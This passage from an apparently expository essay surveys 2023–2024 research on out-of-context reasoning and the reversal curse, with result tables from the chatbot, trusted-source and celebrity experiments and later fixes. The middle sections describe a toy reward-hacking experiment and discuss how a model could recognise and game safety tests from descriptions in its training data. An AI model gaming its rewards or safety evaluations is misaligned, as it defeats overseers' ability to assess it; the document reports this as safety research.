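The team then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. Adding 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots, including one that answers in French, brought it to 37%. A model trained on the worked examples without the rewordings did no better than the untrained model. The team reasoned that real pretraining data also repeat a fact in many phrasings, but did not investigate why rewording helps.

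With both additions, these are the scores for the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest:

| Chatbot and task | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin: answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross: answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raccoon: give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Aardvark: give a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
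| Kakapo: pick out the name in a text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Narwhal: say if a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Quokka: say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |

The average rises with size, but Pangolin, the paper's main illustration, scored zero throughout on this prompt. Nearly all of the smallest model's average comes from Quokka, whose task is to repeat a fixed sentence. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team posted *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* (2023), suspected that the small models were only associating the word "Quokka" with that sentence. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain the trend, because the averages without Quokka still rise, at roughly 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%. The team also found a similar rise on a separate set of tasks. The evidence of a rise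 is much weaker for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, whose two sizes average about 22% and 23%.

Part of the rise reflects general ability, since small models are worse at these tasks even with the instruction in the prompt. Every model did better with the instruction there than out of context. Even the smallest models could learn to recall what each chatbot was supposed to do, but they had more trouble carrying out the task.

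In the two-hop test, the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a company called Latent. One set of documents said that Latent makes Pangolin and another that Pangolin answers in German, so the model had to combine them. LLaMA-13B had the best average score, 9%. GPT-3 answered in German on most inputs with one wording of the prompt, while scores on the other tasks were mostly close to zero. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies. That is convincing if the model didn't also reply in German when the prompt referred to other chatbots. Pangolin had scored zeros on the easier test, which shows that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

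### Learning which sources to trust

The term "out-of-context" comes from *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger from earlier in 2023. It examined which claims a model treats as true when its training data conflict. *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account.

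In a set of 4,000 famous people, the researchers replaced most of the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the strings, such as when xyz was born. Separate documents defined the strings, and each definition opened with one of two meaningless tags, here called "qwerty" and "asdfgh". Definitions tagged "qwerty" always named the person who fitted the answers, and those tagged "asdfgh" always named somebody else.

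In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. Nothing in this new data favoured either tag, but when asked about the new strings, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions had the "qwerty" tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but relied more on the kind that had been useful before. This preference disappeared when the tags in the first stage matched the truth only half the time. When they matched it 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers.

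Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this preference may arise because training on small random batches tends to favour weights at which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. If the gradient of a "qwerty" definition points the same way as the gradients of questions about that string, then learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, before any training on the new strings, they found that the gradients of "qwerty" definitions were better aligned with those of their questions than the gradients of "asdfgh" definitions were. Larger batches weakened the preference, as expected under this explanation, but they also lowered accuracy on everything else.

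Alternatively, the model might store both kinds of definition and retrieve only the trusted ones. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag a string's definition had carried from the model's internal activations during a question, but the classifier failed. A summary of the work under its later title, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, concludes that the retrieval explanation is wrong or incomplete as stated.

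The same preference appeared in an image-recognition network and, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch. The researchers concede that they have no conclusive explanation and used only toy data. They studied the preference because they hoped developers could teach models to discount misinformation, and because they feared models could acquire situational awareness by absorbing true facts about how developers train them.

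Berglund and colleagues ran a similar test with two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which made conflicting claims about the tasks of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, further documents showed which source was right. The team then asked models about the other 20. When TechNews had been right every time, the largest GPT-3 model gave TechNews's answer in 98% of cases. The figure was 100% when TechNews had been right 90% of the time, 92% when it had been right 75% of the time, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable. The model only had to state each chatbot's task, and early attempts to make it perform the task were inconclusive.

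### A toy case of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the scoring did not intend. To see whether out-of-context reasoning could lead to it, the team fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the chatbot descriptions and another on the same data without Pangolin's. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would review a film in one sentence. The score for a reply y was

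R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and german is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. An English review calling *Candyman* "an amazing movie" scored 0.978. A German review of *Requiem for a Dream* scored 10.333.

The copy that had not been trained on text about Pangolin became steadily more positive about films and levelled off at a score of about 0.95. It never learned to earn the bonus for replying in German. The copy trained on that text was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, with an average score of 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs for each copy, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

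Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. In the one-hop test, which used a different prompt, LLaMA-7B had replied in German as Pangolin 9% of the time, and a rate like that would probably be enough to start the process. But the descriptions stated only that Pangolin speaks German, with no mention of a reward for it. The model was therefore imitating Pangolin, which happened to earn ten times as much reward, rather than using knowledge of the scoring to cheat.

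### From the toy task to a dangerous model

These experiments show that a model can act on a description that appeared only in its training data, and that doing so can change what it learns next. A model would have to do much more than this to game its safety tests.

To use what it had read about a safety test, a model would have to recognise the test. The team's prompts asked for a reply from Pangolin or from Latent's assistant, whereas a real safety test may contain nothing that names it. Relevant documents would also be scarcer. Each chatbot had 300 descriptions in a one-hop dataset of 3,150 documents, but a given safety test might appear in a handful of papers among billions of pages. When the team mixed in ordinary web text, up to 80% of the total, accuracy fell only modestly. This suggests that the descriptions need not dominate the data, though it doesn't show that a handful would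 be enough.

Situational awareness would also require the model to apply information from its training to itself. The LessWrong commenter objected that a model can imitate a described character without any sense of self. The model in the experiments imitates seven different chatbots, and it is unlikely to identify itself as all of them. One of the researchers agreed with the commenter that the experiments test out-of-context reasoning and not situational awareness.

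In an appendix they call speculative, Berglund and colleagues suggest how training might produce self-locating knowledge. Suppose developers delete any document that shares a run of 2,000 tokens with another, and the training data includes a paper describing this rule. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must differ. A model that had learned the rule from the paper, and understood that the rule applied to its own training data, could predict this. The team acknowledges that a model might learn the pattern from examples first, in which case self-locating knowledge would not improve its predictions.

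Finally, the model would need misaligned goals and the ability to plan over long periods, neither of which the team tested. They accept that even scores near 100% would not imply a dangerous form of situational awareness. They also point out that GPT-3 could already do things like answer in German, so a harder test would use tasks new to the model. During the project, they noticed another limit, which became known as the reversal curse.

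Later researchers tried to measure situational awareness more directly. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes the SAD benchmark (Laine et al., 2024), which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. The survey also summarises the chatbot experiments as showing that models can pass a test after fine-tuning on its description alone. This summary is generous, because the models averaged 37% and needed 300 rewordings of each description.

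In the LessWrong discussion, the researcher said that "all the motivation for this project" came from wanting to understand and forecast situational awareness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues named the phenomenon first, but they were also thinking about the risks of future systems, so their work is not evidence that researchers without such concerns would have asked the same question in 2023.

Some readers concluded that developers should exclude text about AI safety from pretraining data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also see a case for removing information on how developers evaluate and monitor models. One of the chatbot researchers replied that filtering might conflict with using AI systems to do safety research, and would probably miss some of the material.

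## The discovery of the reversal curse, September 2023

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland noticed the reversal curse while working on *Taken out of context*. The reversal curse paper's statement of contributions credits both with the discovery and with the first version of its third experiment, which trains models on instructions much as the earlier project had. Lukas Berglund designed and ran the other two experiments.

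"The Reversal Curse" claims that if a model trains on sentences that give a name n and then a description d, its probability for the right name when a later prompt contains d, P(n | d), is no higher than its probability for a random name. This is a stronger claim than that models get reversed questions wrong, because it would mean that training on "A is B" does nothing to help the model get from B to A.

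### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent people with unique descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and divided them at random into three groups of thirty. Every training sentence gave the name before the description for the first group, and the description before the name for the second. The third group had sentences in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model being trained a chance to learn that such facts often appear in either order. Including rewordings of each fact, there were 3,600 documents in all. The team then tested the model on the first two groups, using ten new wordings per fact.

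These are the scores for the largest GPT-3 model, counting only answers that matched the expected text exactly:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Guessing at random among the thirty names in a group would be right about 3.3% of the time, and the model did worse than that when the order was reversed.

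A model could score zero and still have learned something, for example if training had raised the right name's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The team therefore compared the log-probabilities of the right name and a random one. In one run of the largest model, the average was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly 3 in 100,000 for either. Across three runs at each of four model sizes, none of the twelve differences was statistically significant.

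In eleven of the twelve runs, however, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. This pattern is a little odd, although the runs share the same thirty facts and so are not independent tests. The random names came from the fine-tuning data. If some belonged to people whose descriptions came before their names in that data, the model had been trained to produce those names after a description, which would bias the comparison slightly against the right name. This bias could have hidden a small gain, but not one close to the 96.7% in the trained order.

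The team acknowledged that a negative result is hard to prove, because some untried setting might work. They tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and a similar range on Llama-7B. They also enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. The smallest model then supplied the name 99.9% of the time when the description had come first in training, and never when the name had come first. Prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short set of numbers placed before the prompt, did not help either.

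GPT-3 could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. After three worked examples, models of all four sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. The models can therefore understand and answer the reversed question, but they cannot retrieve a fact in the reverse direction once it is stored in their weights.

### Real celebrities and reversed instructions

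The second experiment used real people and no fine-tuning. The team took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked about her son.

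These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Its forward score on those pairs is necessarily 100%. The reverse score is also generous, since GPT-4 had ten tries at each question and needed only one success. The team allowed ten tries because the model might name a sibling first. A figure caption gives 28% for GPT-4, which may be the average over the tries.

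Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data mention celebrities before their parents more often than the reverse, but they could not check this without access to the data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. To rule this out as the whole explanation, the team tested Llama-1 models that had not been trained as assistants, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The team calls its conclusions tentative. Because the sample was chosen by starting with famous children, the experiment cannot separate the effect of word order from that of fame.

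In the third experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-1 models of three sizes on instructions for answering 1,100 questions. One version of the data put the question first, as in "Answer 'What was your favourite book as a child?' with 'Charlotte's Web'". The other put the answer first, as in "Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see...", followed by the question. For 1,000 of the questions, the data also included the question with its answer, to show what the instruction meant. The team tested the models on the other 100.

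Every model scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably luck, because a model that has learned a list of answers can pick one that suits the question, and accuracy kept fluctuating between 0% and 7% during training. A thousand demonstrations were evidently not enough to teach the models to use an instruction that gave the answer before the question.

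### The reasons in the paper and on the forum

In the main text, Berglund and colleagues first argue that if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, so a model that has learned one but not the other has failed at a very basic deduction. They call this a simplification, because training teaches a model to predict what people would write, and a model might have drawn the inference without expressing it.

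Their second argument is about meta-learning, or learning how to learn. People often vary the order of a sentence, so a text that contains "the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" is more likely than average to also contain the reversed sentence. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after training on the original, even without any grasp of logic. This is the better argument, because it assumes only that the model predicts text well, which is what it is trained to do.

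The team also compares the effect with human memory. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found that recall is generally harder in reverse. But the team knows of no human effect as stark as the models' score of zero.

None of these arguments depends on AI risk, and neither do the appendices. They cover the datasets, statistics and cost, the privacy of the celebrities' parents, and the comparison with the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues. The main sign of a safety interest, apart from the information hazard review and the support from safety organisations, is a note that *Taken out of context* inspired the work.

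Commenting under the team's LessWrong announcement, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one of the researchers traced the discovery to the work on out-of-context reasoning and connected it with situational awareness, deception and goals that emerge in training. The researcher was less interested in reversal itself than in which out-of-context inferences are possible. So a safety concern led the team to the experiment, though they left it out of the published argument.

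At least one safety-minded reader did not see the work as safety research, and asked why the team had published something that could help developers build more capable models while doing much less for safety. A researcher replied that understanding how models differ from people was worth the risk, and that the finding was unlikely to speed up progress much. Many facts appear in both orders in training data, and nobody had noticed the problem before, so it was probably not limiting models.

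Berglund and colleagues also announced their reversal curse paper on the Alignment Forum, which is for AI safety researchers. The paper appeared in a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on the failures of large models, and then at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The same result from models trained from scratch

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and Yuanzhi Li of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reached the same result in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) without fine-tuning someone else's model. They wanted to know what a model can do with facts it has memorised, such as working out from a birth date whether somebody was born in an even month. If a model was trained on the internet, nobody can tell whether it worked out an answer or repeated one from its training data.

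They solved this by controlling all of the model's training data. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Every biography gave the name first. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues for five more sentences.

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on all the biographies. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, so that they would learn what the questions meant, and tested them on the other half. Some models saw five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled. When the question gave the name, these models answered correctly more than 96% of the time on average.

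Accuracy was close to zero on reversed questions, which Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse knowledge search. The ten tasks ranged from identifying a person by date of birth alone, which several people might share, to giving a first name when all six facts were provided. The models failed at even the easiest task. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some of the facts came before the name. A later version of the paper adds Llama and Mistral models and a dataset fifty times as large, with the same result.

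One of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets repeated the full name at the start of every sentence and shuffled the sentences, so the name appeared after most of the facts as well as before them. Accuracy on reversed questions still stayed near zero. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement of the reversal curse, a reader predicted that a model would learn the reverse direction from texts that mention a person again after giving a fact about them. One of the researchers behind the announcement answered that such a text contains both orders, so the reversal curse would not apply. Allen-Zhu and Li's result suggests that repeating the name is not enough for a model to learn the reverse direction, probably because the model can predict the second mention by copying the first, without inferring it from the facts in between.

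Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, but only as an illustration, because they did not know what was in its training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It was better at finding the previous verse in the Bible when it could write out its steps, first giving the verse's number, then subtracting one, and then reciting the verse with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", which is too strong given this example. In their experiments, the claim holds for models that answer directly and were trained on a fact in only one order.

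Reversal was one of four tasks in the paper, and the models also struggled with two of the others. They could state everyone's birth month almost perfectly, but needed 10,000 training examples to reach about 75% accuracy at deciding whether people were born in an even month, where guessing gives 50%. Allen-Zhu and Li say they wanted to understand how models use stored knowledge, which they consider perhaps the simplest form of logical reasoning. They conclude that language models cannot serve as databases, that questions like these could distinguish people from machines, and that developers should add reversed text to their training data. They do not give AI risk as a reason for the work.

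### Priority and credit

The two groups published too close together for either to have learned of the result from the other's publication. Allen-Zhu and Li say they circulated their paper inside Meta on 18 September 2023. Berglund and colleagues posted theirs publicly on 21 September, and Allen-Zhu and Li followed on 25 September. Each group describes the other's work as concurrent. Grosse and colleagues had published their word-order result in August, but they measured influence scores, not the answers of models trained in one order.

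Berglund and colleagues cite earlier hints in work by Meng and others, who changed individual facts inside a model and found that the change did not carry over to the reverse direction. On LessWrong, one of the researchers said that three projects had independently discovered the result "in some form": the chatbot project, the study by Grosse and colleagues, and the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues on trusted sources. The same researcher called the result basic "once you start exploring this space". Safety concerns motivated all three projects, so safety research does seem to have been a good way to arrive at the question.

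Allen-Zhu and Li also found the effect while studying stored knowledge for its own sake, so the field would have had the result within days even if the safety team had never run its experiments. Other groups could have afforded the work too, since the team reports spending only about $100 on OpenAI's service for each of its first two experiments.

Later papers divide the credit differently. Golovneva and colleagues, who proposed training models on reversed text in 2024, credit the discovery to Allen-Zhu and Li, though they are hardly neutral, because Allen-Zhu is one of their co-authors. Wang and Sun, who look for network designs that avoid the problem, credit Berglund and colleagues with coining the name. The two statements are compatible, and Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that Berglund's group had called the effect the "reversal curse". The name caught on, and Golovneva and colleagues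 use it in their title. Researchers who use it are likely to cite the paper it came from, whichever group they think was first.

### Reactions in autumn 2023

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, praised the paper and said he wished he had thought of writing it. His only complaint was that the first version overlooked earlier work, including his own from 1998 and 2001 on networks that failed to generalise simple relations, and a 1988 article by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that anyone who can understand a in relation to b can also understand b in relation to a, and that neural networks did not guarantee this.

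The resemblance is partial. GPT-3 could handle both forms of the relation, since it reversed facts in its prompt almost perfectly, but it had difficulty reversing facts it had learned in training. Marcus saw this distinction as part of the problem, because users should not have to supply a fact to get the answer. The Decoder also reported that models succeed when the fact is in the prompt.

Other readers thought the result was obvious. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, called it "pretty unsurprising" in a comment on the LessWrong announcement. On his account, a model stores "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as an entry in a look-up table, where one part of the network recognises the input and triggers the output. Getting from the mother to the son would need a separate entry, and nothing in training creates one. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*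 (jbetker, 2023) similarly attributed the curse to how models look up knowledge, not to a weakness in reasoning. One reader showed that GPT-4 could usually name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt suggested listing celebrities and their mothers first, which fits this account. But the result was not obvious to everyone. Another reader would have confidently predicted the opposite for the largest models, and Owain Evans, who led the project, told Marcus that some people had refused to believe that models could have such a basic limitation.

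A more technical objection was that a model has good reason not to reverse every sentence of the form "A is B", since "the apple is red" does not mean that red is the apple. One of the researchers replied that each description in the first experiment fitted only one person, so even a model unsure whether the sentence could be reversed should have made the right name somewhat more likely. The team found no increase. The objector accepted that a good model ought to manage such reversals, but thought people do it by drawing on their knowledge of things like composers and chancellors, not by applying a general rule of logic. The paper's first abstract described the result as "a basic failure of logical deduction". The later version drops that phrase from the abstract and adds that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, though the introduction still includes the logical reading as one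 perspective.

In the longest criticism on LessWrong, a commenter asked why anyone should care. If a model falls short of a logical ideal but does no worse at anything people use it for, the commenter argued, the ideal may be at fault. The commenter added that few people ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and that if more did, the answer would soon appear in training data. The researcher agreed that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders, but replied that the exception would be new research, where an important fact may be recent or little known and appear in only one. This was a reasonable answer, but in 2023 it was a prediction, and neither paper had measured whether models did worse at such work.

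Several commenters proposed training on reversed text as an easy fix. The researchers expected this to work, but it would not answer their question of whether a model can infer the reverse without having seen it.

The most direct challenge to the experiments came in November, when *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (Mayne, 2023) questioned how the team had trained its models. Mayne thought they had split each sentence into a prompt and a completion, and he got better results by training on whole sentences. His test involved a made-up book by Tom Cruise. One of the researchers replied that they had already trained on both parts, as an appendix to their paper confirms. Because Mayne's data contained a single famous name, the model might also have become more likely to answer any question with "Tom Cruise". A LessWrong reader added that, as far as they understood the post, the method had worked for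 Tom Cruise but not for the invented Uriah Hawthorne.

The researchers did concede a smaller problem with their best-known example, Tom Cruise. His mother has gone by more than one name, which makes the question about her son harder for reasons unrelated to word order. They said that they had not known this when they published, and that they should have highlighted a different celebrity.

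## Explaining and repairing the reversal curse, late 2023 to 2024

Neel Nanda had likened a model's stored facts to entries in a look-up table. The comparison is exact for a very simple language model that sees only the current token and predicts the next one from a table of scores, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. To get the probabilities of the next token, the model raises e to the power of each score in the current token's row, then divides each result by their sum.

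In a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, "Barrington", "director", "Hawthorne" and "composer", and all scores set to zero, every next token starts at 25%. The model then trains on the text "Barrington director". With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient descent lowers every score in Barrington's row by the probability the model gave that token, then adds 1 to the score of "director". After one step, the row contains 0.75 for "director" and −0.25 for each of the others.

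| Probability | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "director" after "Barrington" | 25% | 48% | 65% |
| "Barrington" after "director" | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model does not use the row for "director" when it predicts what follows "Barrington". Changing that row would not reduce the loss, so gradient descent does not change it. Training on Hawthorne and the composer in both orders changes only their two rows, so it doesn't help the model predict "Barrington" from "director".

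### A theorem for small models

Real models share weights between tokens, so training on one pair could in principle affect the reverse. Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and colleagues at Berkeley and Meta studied this in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In their simplest model, each token is a random vector with d entries, and the score for token y following token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix that the model learns. If each vector had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, Θ would be the table above. Random vectors overlap a little.

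One training step on the pair (x, y) adds approximately xyᵀ to Θ. This raises the forward score by (x·x)(y·y), which is about 1, and the reverse score by (x·y)². Two random vectors with 1,000 entries typically have an overlap, x·y, of about 0.03, so the reverse score rises by about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues make this precise. Their training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. If L is the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reversed pair, then with high probability, at every time t,

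L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

ε can be arbitrarily small, provided that d is large enough and the weights start small. With ε = 0.01, for example, training could cut the loss to a thousandth of its initial value, and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of its initial value.

A further theorem covers one-layer transformers trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as parent and child. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for sentences in the training data, but it never exceeds 1/M for a reversed sentence missing from that data, where M is the size of the vocabulary.

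The proof assumes that every person or thing is a single token, that the relevant weights start at zero, and that the arrow does not attend to itself. Because of the last assumption, the arrow can attend only to the one token before it, and the paper's formula for the next token depends on A or B but not on the arrow. This reduces the transformer to the look-up table again. It can store a reversed fact, but it cannot distinguish "is the parent of" from "is the child of", so it cannot represent the rule that connects them. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about whether gradient descent would find that rule in a network that could represent it.

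The experiments are better evidence on that point. The team trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, it did no better than chance on the reverse of those 60 pairs. The weights from A to B grew large for every training pair, but the weights from B to A stayed close to zero for the pairs it had seen in only one order. However, 140 examples may be too few for a model to learn the rule that pairs can be reversed.

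Zhu and colleagues also apply the method to two-step reasoning. A one-layer model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences gives C a probability of at most 1/M when asked for the indirect consequence of A. This result is consistent with the near-zero scores on most of the two-hop chatbot tests. The researchers see it as a reason for models to write out intermediate steps.

The paper introduces the reversal curse as a well-known example of failure at simple logical reasoning and doesn't give AI risk as a reason for the work. But Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academic advocates of AI safety research, is a co-author. The acknowledgements also mention a gift from Open Philanthropy to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the safety centre he founded at Berkeley. The original reversal curse paper contains the same conflicting signs about why the work was done.

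### Changing what the model learns to predict

If models fail because they are never trained to predict A from B, then a model that is trained to do so should succeed. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a language model trained to fill in hidden stretches of text using the words on both sides. During training, GLM sometimes had to predict a name from a description that came later in the text.

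The team fine-tuned GLM and Llama on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, with the name always before the description, and then asked for the name. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Description from name | Name from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3 | 0 |
| GLM-2B | Fill in blanks | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0 | 0 |
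| GLM-10B | Fill in blanks | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3 | 0 |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.7 | 0 |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.0 | 71.7 |

The GLM rows are the most informative because the same pretrained network fails or succeeds on the same facts depending on how it is fine-tuned. They also show that learning to fill in blanks during pretraining doesn't prevent the reversal curse when a model later learns new facts by next-token prediction.

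The team's method, BICO, gives Llama a similar objective. Llama's attention normally covers only earlier tokens, but BICO extends it to later tokens during fine-tuning. It treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind, because Llama was never trained on positions ahead of the current one. In half of the training steps, BICO hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them. The other steps use ordinary next-token prediction, because without it the model tended to keep generating text instead of ending its answer. At test time, the model reads from left to right as usual.

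The gains were much smaller on more practical tasks. On school maths problems that give the answer and ask for one of the starting numbers, accuracy rose from 5.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.5% with BICO. The team also fine-tuned Llama on 100 Chinese phrases with their English translations, then tested it on translating from English to Chinese. Accuracy was 51% before fine-tuning, 63% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% with BICO. Accuracy in the reverse direction therefore rose even after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model already knew some Chinese and may mainly have learned what kind of answer to give.

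BICO also failed in an important case, where the training data put the description first and the test gave the name. It raised the probability of the right description but hardly changed the number of exact matches. Lv and colleagues suggest that pretrained models associate a name with many possible descriptions, and so don't strongly favour any one.

These papers present the reversal curse as an intriguing fault in otherwise capable models and as an obstacle to uses that need high factual accuracy. They don't mention AI risk.

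### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, offer a more general account. The probability of a two-token text can be broken down, or factorised, in two ways:

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

For true probabilities, the two products are equal. A language model learns only the factors in the first product, and its training does not make its values for the second agree. A text of D tokens has D! such factorisations, one for each order of predicting the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues say that a model suffers from the factorization curse if predicting the tokens in some other order gives the text a different probability than the order it was trained on.

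Suppose half of the training texts are "Paris France" and half are "Rome Italy". A trained model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "France" a probability of 1 after it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first word is "Paris" given that the second is "France" is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. The model has learned everything needed for this calculation, but it doesn't perform it when a prompt begins with "France". It applies its weights to the prompt directly, although no training text began with that word.

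The remedy is to train on every order. The team's preferred method hides a random selection of tokens, and the share it hides also varies at random between 0 and 100%. If it hides k of the D tokens, the loss is

(D / k) × (sum of −log P(hidden token | visible tokens) over the k hidden tokens)

averaged over random choices of k and of the tokens to hide. The varying share is what distinguishes this from the older masked language models, such as BERT, which hide a fixed share. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, a ten-token description disappears completely about six times in a billion. In almost every training example, the model can therefore rely on the parts it still sees. With a share drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, all ten tokens disappear about 9% of the time. This may partly explain why BICO, with its fixed 15%, could recover short names but not long descriptions.

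Kitouni and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. One asked for the value belonging to a made-up key, or the reverse, and another used invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. For the third, the team built a test called WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages, choosing facts that a passage states in one order and asking about them in both. Each cell gives the percentage correct in the trained order and then in the reverse:

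| Task | Next token | Next token, plus reversed text | Fixed share hidden | Random share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 21 / 22 | 100 / 100 |
| Name and birth date | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 8 / – | 100 / 68 |
| WikiReversal | 14 / 4.3 | – | 3.4 / 2.7 | 11 / 7.9 |

The method does very well on artificial data, but on Wikipedia it gains 3.6 points in the reverse direction and loses 3 in the trained one, so the average barely changes. It also learns slowly; on the biographies, reverse accuracy kept improving long after accuracy in the trained direction had reached 100%. The team acknowledges that predicting from any part of a text is much harder than predicting the next word. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a model about seventy times larger, by ordinary next-token prediction gave 21% accuracy in the trained direction but only 5.2% in reverse, about the same as before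 fine-tuning.

The same objective, which hides a random share of the tokens during training, also solved a small planning puzzle. The model sees several paths leading out from one point and must name the steps along the path that reaches a given end. Training with this objective scored 100%, while next-token training scored 50%, which a model can get by guessing the first step and then following the path. This extends the claim beyond recall, though only on a minimal task. The objective is closely related to diffusion models for text, which later researchers tested for the reversal curse.

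Kitouni and colleagues introduce the reversal curse as a well-studied cause of hallucination, in which a model makes up false statements. In their example, a model could memorise every player's record in a database of footballers and still invent an answer when asked who played in a given position. They want models that retrieve facts reliably, and they don't appeal to AI risk.

### Training on reversed text

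A developer can also leave the model and its objective alone and change the data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on each text twice, once as written and once reversed. The model still predicts from left to right, and the reversed text acts as a kind of second language. The team, all at Meta, compared four ways of reversing. They work like this on the sentence "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer":

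| Method | Reversed text |
|---|---|
| Token reversal | As for words, but long words also break up, so "Pfe-iffer" might become "iffer-Pfe" |
| Word reversal | Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise |
| Random segment reversal | Lee Pfeiffer / son of Mary / is the / Tom Cruise |

Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find names and keeps each one intact. Random segment reversal, which needs no such program, cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to k tokens, then reverses their order and puts a special marker between them. The cuts change each time the text appears in training.

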